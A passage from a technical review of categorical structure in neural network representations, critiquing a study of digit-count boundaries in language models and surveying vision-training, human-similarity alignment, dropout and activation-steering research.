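The false boundary at 150 is also a less clean control than the one at 15. The instruction-tuned Llama gained 0.017 at 150 and 0.023 at 10, and Mistral gained 0.042 at 150 and 0.060 at 10, although Cacioli describes the gains at 150 as far smaller than those at 10. A perfectly logarithmic layer would have a negative gain at a false boundary, so something other than the number of digits seems to make these distances uneven, perhaps that 150 is a round number. Cacioli suspects leakage from the boundary at 100, but every number in this range has three digits.

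### Temperatures and invented words

Cacioli tested whether a category of meaning can produce a jump without a change in format, using eighteen temperatures from −20 to 100 °C with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. All six models had negative gains, from −0.069 to −0.009, so the continuous prediction fitted better. Cacioli takes this as strong evidence that the jumps for numbers come from format.

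The range of temperatures weakens this control because the number of digits changes at 10 and at 100, and a minus sign appears below zero. If these format changes cause jumps, they enlarge distances within the cold category, for example between 9 and 10 degrees, and within the hot category, between 99 and 100. This would weaken the evidence for a boundary at 22 and could hide a small effect of meaning. A range from 11 to 35 degrees would avoid the problem.

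Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm either, so the continuous prediction must have changed, and Cacioli does not explain what replaced it.

The words "hot" and "cold" also lack a sharp border. Twenty-two degrees is pleasant for a room, cold for coffee and dangerously low for a person's body temperature. A model that had learned this would probably not separate 21 from 23. Cacioli acknowledges that the border is fuzzy and suggests sharper categories, such as singular and plural.

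A second false boundary, at 43 degrees, gave gains of −0.065 to −0.054. Cacioli considers the two sets of results equally negative, but the gain at the hot–cold boundary was closer to zero in four of the six models. In Qwen, it was −0.009 at the hot–cold boundary and −0.063 at 43 degrees. The difference may be due to the second test's narrower range of 35 to 51 degrees, but the data don't clearly rule out an effect of meaning.

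The other control used seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", in place of the numbers 4 to 20. When the models were given no information about the words' order, the gains at the position corresponding to 10 were between −0.023 and 0.004. When a preamble gave the complete order, the gains rose to between 0.004 and 0.017. Cacioli calls this a weak form of the effect, 3 to 10 times smaller than for real numbers. The ratios calculated from the published gains vary more widely, from about 2 in Llama and Qwen to 16 in Gemma.

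These small gains probably have nothing to do with categories. The preamble put the words in order, but order alone doesn't mark the seventh word as the start of a new group. The gains are better treated as the background level the method finds where no boundary exists. The instruction-tuned Llama's gain of 0.023 at 10 is only about twice this background level of 0.012.

The invented words also cannot isolate the effect of format. Replacing "9" and "10" with "glorp" and "blicket" removes both the change in the number of digits and everything the model has learned about 9 and 10 from text, and either could explain why the warping shrinks.

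### Does the input format suffice?

Llama provides the best test of the claim about format, but its results don't seem to support Cacioli's conclusion. Cacioli reasons that because Llama has a jump without any change in the number of tokens, a change in the number of characters must be sufficient. But Llama receives token indexes, such as 24 or 605, rather than characters, and the indexes don't indicate that one stands for a single character and the other for two. A copy of Llama with random weights would have no basis for grouping the one-digit numbers together. The trained model must have learned the difference from the way people use these numbers.

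A language model has many opportunities to learn a boundary between 9 and 10 from text. Text contains phrases such as "double-digit growth", and numbers of different lengths appear in different contexts, such as list numbers, ages or prices. Many style guides tell writers to spell out numbers below ten, which makes "9 cases" rarer in edited prose than it would otherwise be. A model that predicts text well should respond to these differences, which could separate its representations of 9 and 10 even if it had no general representation of two-digit numbers.

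The jump at 10 appears in both versions of Llama, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning. The gain was 0.032 in the base model and 0.023 in the instruction-tuned one, and the neighbour ratios were 1.71 and 1.57. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and Cacioli attributes the pattern to "distributional statistics of digit strings" in that text. On that account, the jump is learned, although not from explicit labels.

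The location of the jump is also hard to explain by format. Cacioli suggests that the input layer already contains the jump and later layers amplify it, but the gain was absent from the early layers of all six models.

For the models that split numbers into digits, the absence of a jump in the first layer may be an artefact of the method. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion preprint, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each number. If the boundary study did the same, the first layer would have the same activations for 4 and 14, since both end in the token "4", and couldn't show a boundary in any format. In Llama every number has its own token, so the absence is more informative and suggests that the jump develops as the model processes the sentence.

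For Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, format alone could still produce the jump, because their input gets longer at 10. Running the same sentences through copies of these models with random weights would be an easy way to test this. If the jump also appeared in those copies, learning would not be necessary to produce it. Cacioli did not report such a control, which is the most important omission in the study.

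Another test would be to write the one-digit numbers as 04 to 09, so that every number has two characters. In a related experiment, described in the blog post *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, which was not peer reviewed, Yadav (2026) trained linear probes to estimate a number's size as a weighted sum of hidden-state activations. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed width lowered the share of variance explained by at most 0.04, so the models don't need the raw length of a number to represent its size. The post doesn't report whether a jump at 10 survives padding.

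Cacioli also links the jump to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory that efficient learning stretches a representation at category boundaries. The connection is loose because, in that theory, stretching reduces errors where category membership is uncertain, and the number of digits in 10 is never uncertain.

### Shared digits instead of a boundary

Another explanation, which doesn't involve a boundary, is that the numbers 10 to 19 all begin with 1. A model that represents strings with shared digits as similar would place these numbers close together and the one-digit numbers further away.

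Edit distance is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Changing 8 to 9 takes one edit, 9 to 10 takes two, and 10 to 11 takes one. Of the 136 pairs of numbers from 4 to 20, 60 of the 66 that cross the boundary between 9 and 10 are two edits apart, and 61 of the 70 that don't are one edit apart. Edit distance therefore gives the same prediction as the boundary for 89% of the pairs.

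The false boundary at 15 doesn't help to separate warping from edit distance. Any two numbers from 11 to 19 are one edit apart, so edit distance also predicts no jump there. The range for the boundary at 100 has a similar problem, because its numbers below 100 begin with 7, 8 or 9 and the rest begin with 1.

Two other studies provide independent evidence that a number's written string affects how similar models treat it as being to other numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that language models' similarity judgements for pairs of numbers combined edit distance with logarithmic distance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for purposes such as search. In 19 of them, the similarity between numbers followed the written string more closely than the quantity.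 These studies used ratings and whole-text embeddings, so they don't show that edit distance explains the hidden states in Cacioli's six models.

The fifteen pairs on which the explanations disagree could decide between them. For example, 4 and 14 are on opposite sides of the boundary but only one edit apart. If shared digits matter, 14 should be represented closer to 4 than 13 is, despite being further away in quantity, whereas 13 should be closer if only the boundary matters. The reverse case is 19 and 20, which have the same number of digits but are two edits apart. Adding edit distance to the regression would use all of these cases and could be done with the existing hidden states.

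A wave-like representation of numbers could be a third source of a close relation between 4 and 14. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that models share a sinusoidal representation. If one of its waves repeats every ten numbers, that wave has the same value at 4 and 14. In the companion preprint, Cacioli planned to look for such waves only if simple curves fitted the distances badly. The curves fitted well, so Cacioli did not run that analysis, but a good overall fit doesn't exclude a smaller periodic part.

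The logarithmic scale still holds as a first approximation. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) recovered the logarithms of numbers from hidden states with linear probes. In the companion preprint, which covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, Cacioli found that logarithmic size explained 55–63% of the variance in distances, while the number of digits explained 8–15%. The range for digits is similar to the 5% and 15% that the boundary at 10 added in Llama and Mistral. The number of digits, or something closely related to it, therefore has a real but secondary influence.

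### Models that can't name the category

For the naming task, Cacioli asked the five instruction-tuned models to choose between two labels for each number. The question had three versions, with the labels "small" and "large", "single-digit" and "multi-digit", or "one digit" and "two digits". Each model answered twice, once with the options in each order.

When the labels were "single-digit" and "multi-digit", Gemma switched from one to the other sharply at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 to 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi had no usable switch, although their hidden states jumped at 10, as Gemma's and Qwen's did. Gemma and Qwen were also the two models that succeeded at 100. Cacioli calls a jump with a correct label "classic" categorical perception, and a jump without the label "structural".

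Qwen's success is doubtful. To pass, a model had to switch answers within one step of the boundary, but Cacioli describes Qwen's switch as one to two steps late. The switch also came at nearly the same place in all three versions. If a model calls 10 a one-digit number and starts answering "large" and "two digits" at the same number, it may be judging rough size in both cases. Only Gemma clearly named the category, and its switch moved by more than two steps when the wording changed. Some of that movement is reasonable, because "large" doesn't have to begin at 10.

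The other models may have the category even though they failed the test. Mistral strongly preferred one answer position. If a model always chooses option A, it gives the "two digits" label almost no probability in one order and almost all of it in the other, so the average is 0.50 for every number, whatever the model knows. An open question such as "How many digits does 12 have?" would avoid the choice between A and B.

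The details of a test can greatly affect a model's score. In the boundary study, Mistral chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time. In the companion preprint, the same version of Mistral scored 50.0% on questions like "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" because it always favoured one position. Cacioli interpreted the 50.0% score as a real inability to compare numbers, but the later result from the boundary study makes this unlikely.

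Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap with better evidence on both sides. They asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, and tested it on new pairs:

| Model | Correct answers in words | Correct answers read from hidden states |
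|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 55% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% |

The models' hidden states contained the answer, but their written answers usually didn't reflect it. Brief training on the task raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 57% to 92% across seven models. The models had therefore failed mostly because they couldn't access the information in their hidden states or didn't understand the question. Yuchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 answered 94% of questions correctly without such training, so the gap between hidden states and written answers may be much smaller in larger models.

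Cacioli's result could have the same explanation. The hidden states may contain the number of digits in a form that the models use for predicting text but not for answering A or B. If so, "structural" describes a model that can't report the category in this test, and there is no reason to think its jump has a different cause from Gemma's. Across the six models, the sharpness of the switch was almost uncorrelated with the size of the jump (−0.14), but six models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. The base Llama's result isn't informative here because it was never trained to answer such questions.

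Cacioli trained a linear classifier to separate 4–9 from 10–20, and it was always right. This doesn't settle the question, because one would expect perfect accuracy with seventeen points in a space of thousands of dimensions. It would be better to train the classifier on some numbers and test it on others far from the boundary.

### Confidence in place of accuracy

The number comparisons were too easy to reveal an advantage at the boundary, so Cacioli could not test four of the registered hypotheses, including two about how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. Cacioli instead compared the models' confidence on different pairs of numbers. A model gives options A and B each a score, or logit, before choosing one, and Cacioli measured confidence as the gap between the two scores.

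Confidence was higher for pairs that cross the boundary than for pairs the same logarithmic distance apart on one side of it. In Llama the average gap was 8.39 for crossing pairs and 7.77 for the others, a difference of 8%. In Qwen the difference was only 1%. The difference was statistically significant in every model except Phi, with effect sizes from 0.23 to 0.55 standard deviations.

The pattern across distances doesn't fit well with Cacioli's conclusion that the warping carries through to behaviour. The difference was significant for pairs 0.30 to 0.60 apart, but not for those 0.10 to 0.20 apart. If the boundary adds a constant distance, it should matter most for close pairs such as 9 and 10, where that distance makes up the largest part of the total.

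A model could also become more confident across the boundary without using the warped distances. A whole number with more digits is always larger, so the model can compare two numbers by digit count alone if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary, but not otherwise. This shortcut should also help with close pairs, so it doesn't explain the whole pattern either.

The measure also ignores which answer the model prefers. The base Llama had the largest effect size, even though it chose by position and was right only half the time. Its scores were slightly further apart for crossing pairs, by 0.015, but this can't mean it found those pairs easier to tell apart. Only the four models that answered correctly provide evidence about discrimination. For them, comparing other pairs that differ in length, such as 99 and 100, with pairs that don't, such as 19 and 20, would help separate the effect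 of a boundary from that of a simple rule about length.

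## Can training strengthen or weaken category structure?

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama had the same pretraining, so comparing them can't reveal much about how a training objective shapes categories. A controlled test requires networks that differ only in their training objective. Most of the controlled evidence comes from vision, because image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train hundreds of them.

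### Nine losses, one set of photographs

A classifier's loss, the quantity that training minimises, rewards the network for telling classes apart. It has no term that rewards keeping the differences within a class, so how much of them survives depends on side effects of the loss. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses on ImageNet. With each loss they trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and measured class separation in the last hidden layer:

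$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

*R*² is one minus the ratio of the mean cosine distance between two images of the same class to the mean over all pairs of images. It is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as any others and 1 if every class shrinks to a point, as in neural collapse. Training with plain cross-entropy gave an *R*² of 0.349, so two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two images picked at random.

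Like the categoricality index, *R*² can be high without any stretching at a boundary. But all the networks learned from the same images, so the differences in *R*² between losses come from training.

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the representations were useful for other tasks. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each of eight other image collections, including one of car models and one of cat and dog breeds.

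| Loss | Difference from plain cross-entropy | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | Targets slightly short of all-or-nothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | A separate yes-or-no question for each class | 0.427 | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | Noise in the last hidden layer | 0.461 | 77.5% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
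| Logit normalisation | Output scores scaled to a fixed length | 0.517 | 77.8% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra weight penalty | A stronger penalty on large output weights | 0.572 | 77.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | A penalty on large output scores | 0.601 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | Scores that ignore the length of the activations | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | A fixed target for every score | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

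Every alternative loss function increased class separation. ImageNet accuracy rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, but accuracy on cars fell by up to 45 points. Across the nine loss functions, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93.

One likely reason is that plain cross-entropy allows differences within a class. Suppose a network gives two photos of cats scores of 10 and 20 for "cat" and a score of 0 for each of the other 999 classes. The losses are 0.04 and almost 0, so training does little to make the photos' representations more alike. Squared error sets one target score for the correct class, so at least one photo is penalized whenever their scores differ.

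### Turning one dial

The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single number within one of them. Cosine softmax calculates the cosine between the activations and each class's output weights, then divides it by a temperature, τ. If the cosine for the correct class exceeds the cosine for every other class by Δ, the network's probability for the correct class (leaving out biases) is

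$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}}.$$

For a probability of 99%, the lead Δ must be about 11.5 times the temperature τ. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.12 is enough, so images of the same class can point in quite different directions. At 0.08, the lead must be 0.92, which leaves little room for variation within a class, because even complete neural collapse would give a lead of only about 1.

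| Temperature | Lead needed for 99% | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.358 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.693 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 89.3% |

Above 0.04, accuracy on ImageNet stopped improving, but class separation kept rising and accuracy on cars kept falling. The objective can therefore make a representation much more categorical without improving the network's accuracy on the task it was trained on. Conversely, Kornblith and colleagues improved accuracy by training on altered copies of the images, with hardly any change in class separation.

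### Separated for which classes?

The pets are an exception to the trade-off, because networks with slightly more separation did slightly better on them. Of the 37 breeds in that collection, 25 are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new classifiers to recognise ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, networks with more separation again did better, and those trained with plain cross-entropy did worst. The researchers conclude that the separated representations are overfitted to the training classes, though not to the training images. A network can recognise a convertible while ignoring the details that distinguish one maker's convertible from another's, but the car task depends on those details.

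The drop in accuracy on new tasks also occurs only when the network is frozen. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the weights on the new tasks, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss function. The loss functions had produced similar representations through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and retraining changes the later layers a lot anyway.

Later work treats the trade-off as real but more specific. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes tight clusters as helpful for detecting inputs unlike any in the training set, though the same compression may remove features that new tasks need. For learning new classes from a few examples, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires collapse only along the directions that matter for the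 decision. Suppose two new classes have their means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and their members vary by up to 1 along the first axis and up to 10 along the second. Assigning each member to the nearer mean classifies them all correctly, although the classes are far from collapsed.

The 2026 paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that measures of collapse on the new dataset predict which pretrained models transfer well. This is compatible with the 2020 result, which concerned collapse on the old classes, because tight clusters help when they match the categories of the next task.

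### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Researchers can also change the objective by keeping the loss but changing the categories. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with 2 to 64 labels instead of 1,000.

They made the labels from the representations of an already trained network, such as CLIP. They found the principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most, then split the images in half at the median of the first component, split them again at the median of the second, and so on. Three splits give eight classes. For example, an image above the first median, below the second and above the third belongs to the class + − +. A label from eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label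 from 1,000 classes.

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with human judgments from the THINGS collection, in which 12,340 people saw three pictures of objects at a time and chose the odd one out. These 4.7 million choices yield a dissimilarity matrix for 1,854 objects, which they compared with each network's matrix by rank correlation. They used 370 of the objects to choose the layer and the rest to score it.

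Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's judgements better than the same design trained on 1,000. The eight-class network with labels from CLIP also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. It had the better match for 82% of the individual objects. The advantage over 1,000 classes also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and a vision transformer.

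The team also compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas, networks trained on a few broad classes resembled the brain data at least as closely as networks trained on 1,000 classes. In the early visual areas, training made little difference.

The choice of coarse categories matters. Training on labels based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness, gave a worse match to the higher visual areas than no training. A network trained on eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, did as well as the 1,000-class network on the human brain data and better on the similarity judgements.

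The handmade classes are important because labels from CLIP carry some of what CLIP learned from its own, much larger training set. This also limits what we can conclude from another result, in which networks trained on 10,000 images with CLIP-derived labels beat a 1,000-class network trained on the full collection of about a million images.

The human comparison also favours broad categories. Most pairs of the 1,854 objects, such as a gorilla and an engine, are unlike each other, so a network can score well by separating animals, food and vehicles. The scores for single objects have the same limitation, because they compare each object with all the others. A comparison within one category, such as animals, would show whether the eight-class network also captures finer similarities. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising specific objects must require further learning.

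Four classes that overlapped in the representation space of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, occupied separate regions in a similar network trained on those four labels. Mehta and Bonner call this more categorical and note that it is expected. They didn't measure distances along a continuum, but their networks would suit the test that the digit experiments lacked, because the networks learned from the same images with different labels. A morph between two dog breeds crosses a category boundary for the 1,000-class network but usually not for the eight-class one, so only the first should show a peak between the breeds.

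### Learning from people's odd ones out

Developers can train models directly on human-like similarities instead of relying on the right labels to produce them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They argue that vision models represent the differences between dog breeds fairly well, but not the broader relation between dogs and fish.

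Even 4.7 million human choices cover only one image for each of the 1,854 objects, so the team used them to build a teacher. They took a large pretrained model and learned a linear transformation (plus a constant) of its representations that predicts which image people pick as the odd one out. If *S*<sub>ab</sub> is the similarity between images *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that people find them the most similar pair among images *i*, *j* and *k* is

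$$q_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 between a lizard and a dog, 1 between the lizard and a fern, and 0 between the dog and the fern. With τ = 1, the probabilities for these pairs are 67%, 24% and 9%. The team fitted the teacher to estimates of how divided people are on each triplet, so the teacher learns that some choices are close.

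The team then sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. They used the teacher to judge ten million triplets of these photographs, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and then fine-tuned several other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the fine-tuning penalized moving the weights far from their original values, which was meant to preserve fine distinctions.

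To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels. Chance is 33%. The last column gives the average agreement between one person and the majority of the others.

| Level | Before | After | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (broadly different categories) | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine (within one category) | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

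The improvement was largest for coarse judgements, on which an ordinary classifier had been barely better than chance. For fine judgements, the best model stayed at 63%. In the study's sampling scheme, a "class boundary" triplet has two images of one class and one of another, so good classifiers already did well on it. The term doesn't refer to ambiguous images.

The changes in geometry followed the hierarchy of categories. Images from the same everyday category, such as two dogs, tended to move closer together. Images from the same broad category, such as two animals, moved somewhat closer, and images from different broad categories moved apart. In one model, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but afterwards they were closer to other animals. The images were the same before and after, so their similarity to each other can't explain these changes.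 Nobody measured whether distances grew most at the borders between categories.

Performance on later tasks also improved. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. It also rose for every model on tests with unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. The models' uncertainty also followed people's response times more closely than before, especially on coarse judgements.

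This need not contradict the 2020 finding that separation harms transfer, because the two studies changed different aspects of the representation. The alternative losses pulled together the examples within each of 1,000 narrow classes, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues rearranged the classes relative to one another and tried to keep the detail inside them. The tests also differed. Broad groupings help a lot when there is a single example per class, while a classifier with a full training set, as in the 2020 tests, can use small details if they are still there.

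Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks to compare models with human similarity judgments. Models that combine vision and language matched people best, followed by CLIP's image encoders and then ordinary classifiers. But the researchers asked the vision-language models for ratings and calculated distances between the other models' representations, so the difference may not come from training alone.

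### Does dropout work differently at a boundary?

Digit classifiers became more categorical without dropout, so dropout isn't the source of warping. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal propose that the category structure instead determines what dropout does.

They build on work by Bouthillier and colleagues, who treat dropout as a way of making extra training examples. Each extra example is roughly the input that would produce the same activity in the network without noise. These examples scatter less near a category border, as in the earlier simulations, because activation changes faster there. If a unit's activation rises by 4 per unit of input at the border and by 0.4 well inside a category, a random error of 0.2 in the activation corresponds to an input shift of 0.05 at the border and 0.5 inside. The extra examples therefore vary more inside a category and stay closer to the original near the border,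 where a larger shift could give them the wrong label. Noise added directly to the input has the same size everywhere, so it may be too weak inside categories and too strong near the borders.

If this is right, more dropout should be useful wherever the category structure is already strong, such as in deep layers and late in training. Dropout would then strengthen the structure further, which would allow still more dropout. The evidence covers only some of these steps:

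| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The extra examples scatter less near the border | Simulations with one or two numbers per stimulus |
| Dropout makes layers more categorical | A slightly steeper rise with depth in digit classifiers; similar findings by Mehrer and colleagues |
| The best amount of dropout rises with depth | One experiment on small photographs, with two hidden layers |
| Dropout should increase during training | Experiments by Morerio and colleagues in 2017 |
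| Uneven noise is what makes dropout beneficial | Conjecture |

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal say the last step is speculative. Developers often use more dropout in deep, dense layers, which is consistent with their predictions, but this may be because those layers tend to have many weights and so overfit easily. To isolate the proposed mechanism, an experimenter could adjust the noise so that the extra examples scatter evenly across the input space, keep its average strength the same, and check whether dropout still helps.

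The 2020 comparison of losses independently supports the second claim. In it, dropout in the last hidden layer raised class separation from 0.349 to 0.461 but lowered accuracy on cars by almost six points, so a change that helps on the original task may hurt performance on others.

### Training method and architecture

Training also affects where a network's category borders lie among its possible inputs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 100 small photographs was from the nearest border and how sharply that border curved. All the networks they tested had classified these photographs correctly.

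For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would change the network's answer. They then looked for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued this way for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The border was close to the photograph in many directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions.

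In adversarial training, a network also learns the correct labels for images altered to fool it. Compared with ordinary training, this made the borders between classes flatter and moved them further from the photographs. For eight of the ten classes, the neighbouring classes also became more varied and corresponded less to similarity in meaning. In contrast, two ResNets with different designs and accuracies had similar borders when they were trained the same way.

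Paiton and colleagues conclude that training method has much more influence than architecture. The main comparison covers only two related architectures, so the conclusion may not extend to very different ones. In the colour experiments, VGG19 lacked the borders that the ResNets shared, and in the digit classifiers, convolutional layers were less categorical than dense ones.

These measurements are only indirect evidence about warping, because they show where the answer changes in pixel space, not how far apart a hidden layer places the images. In the six-sound example, both layers had the border in the same place, but only one was warped. Adversarial training might compress the region around each photograph and concentrate the change at the border, or it might spread the change more evenly over the longer distance. Comparing the hidden-layer distances between neighbouring images on the same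 morph before and after adversarial training would distinguish the two.

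## Can category structure be edited inside a trained model?

Retraining changes many weights at once, so it can't show whether one feature of a layer's geometry matters. Researchers can instead keep the weights fixed and change the hidden states while the model runs, a technique known as steering. These edits can change a model's answers or make a category harder for a classifier to detect. Nobody seems to have shown that an edit can reduce the stretch at a category boundary.

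### Four different edits

"Editing a category" could mean four things, and the six sounds from the first section show how they differ. In the warped layer, the sounds lie at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 5.6, 5.8 and 6. Suppose a later layer labels everything above 3.5 as /da/.

| Edit | Positions after the edit | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Move the third sound across the boundary | 1, 1.2, 5.4, 5.6, 5.8, 6 | The third sound gets the other label and the rest keep theirs |
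| Move the boundary | 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 7.8, 8, 8.2 | The label switches at a different point on the continuum |
| Reduce the stretch | 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | The gap at the boundary shrinks to the size of the others, and the labels don't change |
| Remove the category | 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 3.3, 3.5, 3.7 | New classifiers of several kinds, trained on the edited layer, do no better than guessing |

The first two edits both turn the third sound into a /da/ and produce the same labels, so the labels can't be used to tell which edit was made. In the second row every sound has moved up by 2.2, so the warping is unchanged and the largest gap is still between the third and fourth sounds. The decision border, however, is now between the second and third.

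This happens whenever an experimenter adds the same vector *s* to every hidden state, because the vector cancels out of every difference:

$$\lVert (h_i+s)-(h_j+s)\rVert = \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert.$$

Such an edit can't reduce the stretch in the layer where it is made, at least in Euclidean distance. But it can change cosine distances, which depend on the origin, and distances in later layers, which don't respond linearly.

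Warping also makes a border harder to move. If the six sounds were evenly spaced from 1 to 6, adding slightly more than 0.5 would relabel the third one. In the warped layer, relabeling that sound takes more than 2.1, and slightly more than 2.5 would relabel all three /ba/ sounds. A small steering vector may therefore not change any labels, because the categories are far apart.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a moved border from a weaker distinction. Let *H* be the share of two-digit numbers that a model labels "two digits" and *F* the share of one-digit numbers that it gives the same label. If *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

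$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the model tells the groups apart, and the criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant it is to answer "two digits". If steering raises *H* from 84% to 93% and *F* from 16% to 31%, the criterion falls from 0 to −0.5, but *d*′ stays at 2. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to a language model's decision about whether to act, and uses steering to shift the criterion. It evaluates the edit by the model's behaviour instead of the geometry of the steering direction.

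### Adding a category direction

To steer along a category, an experimenter first needs a direction for it. The usual tool is a linear probe. In the study of number boundaries, Cacioli trained one by ridge regression on the averaged hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is 0 for a one-digit number and 1 for a two-digit number, ridge regression finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

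$$\sum_i (z_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \kappa\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, infinitely many directions would fit equally well, because seventeen numbers can't determine thousands of weights. The category direction is the unit vector *v* = *w*/‖*w*‖, and the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert w\rVert v,$$

with α between 0.25 and 1. Since ‖*w*‖*v* is simply *w*, the full dose adds the probe's own weights to the hidden state.

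Cacioli applied this to the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B while it answered which of two numbers is larger, and measured the change in its confidence (the gap between its scores for the two answers). Ten random vectors of the same length served as controls.

| Layer | Change in confidence, category direction | Average change, random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
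| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The edit had almost no effect in the middle and later layers, even though warping was strong there. Cacioli concludes that the computation happens in early layers, where the geometry is still forming, and describes the later layers as causally inert. Cacioli reports that the effect drops about 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, but the paper's figures give a 34-fold drop, and 60-fold matches the drop from layer 5 to layer 27.

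The model's average confidence was about 8, so even the largest change, 0.621, was only about 8% of it. The edit raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8, which Cacioli attributes to the category direction having opposite roles at different depths.

This experiment doesn't directly test any of the four edits. Cacioli didn't report whether an edited 9 received the "two digits" label or whether the distance between 9 and 10 changed. The result is limited to the influence of one direction on one kind of question in one model.

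### Was the later geometry really inactive?

The size of the added vector could explain much of the drop, because adding *w* is a weaker test when the categories are better separated. Let *D* be the distance between the two category means. A well-fitted probe has to score the two-digit mean about 1 higher than the one-digit mean, so adding *w* moves a hidden state by about 1/*D* along the line between the means, which is about 1/*D*² of the distance between them. If *D* were 1 in an early layer and 4 in a later one, the full dose would cover the whole distance in the early layer but only a sixteenth of it in the later one.

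Hidden states in models of this kind usually get longer from layer to layer, so a large difference in *D* is plausible. Cacioli doesn't report the lengths of the hidden states or the added vectors, so readers can't tell how strong the intervention was at each layer. The random vectors control for length within a layer but not between layers.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* avoids this problem by scaling the vector to the layer. If *r̄* is the average length of a hidden state and *d* is the number of units, the edit adds

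$$\lambda\,\hat w\,\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt d},$$

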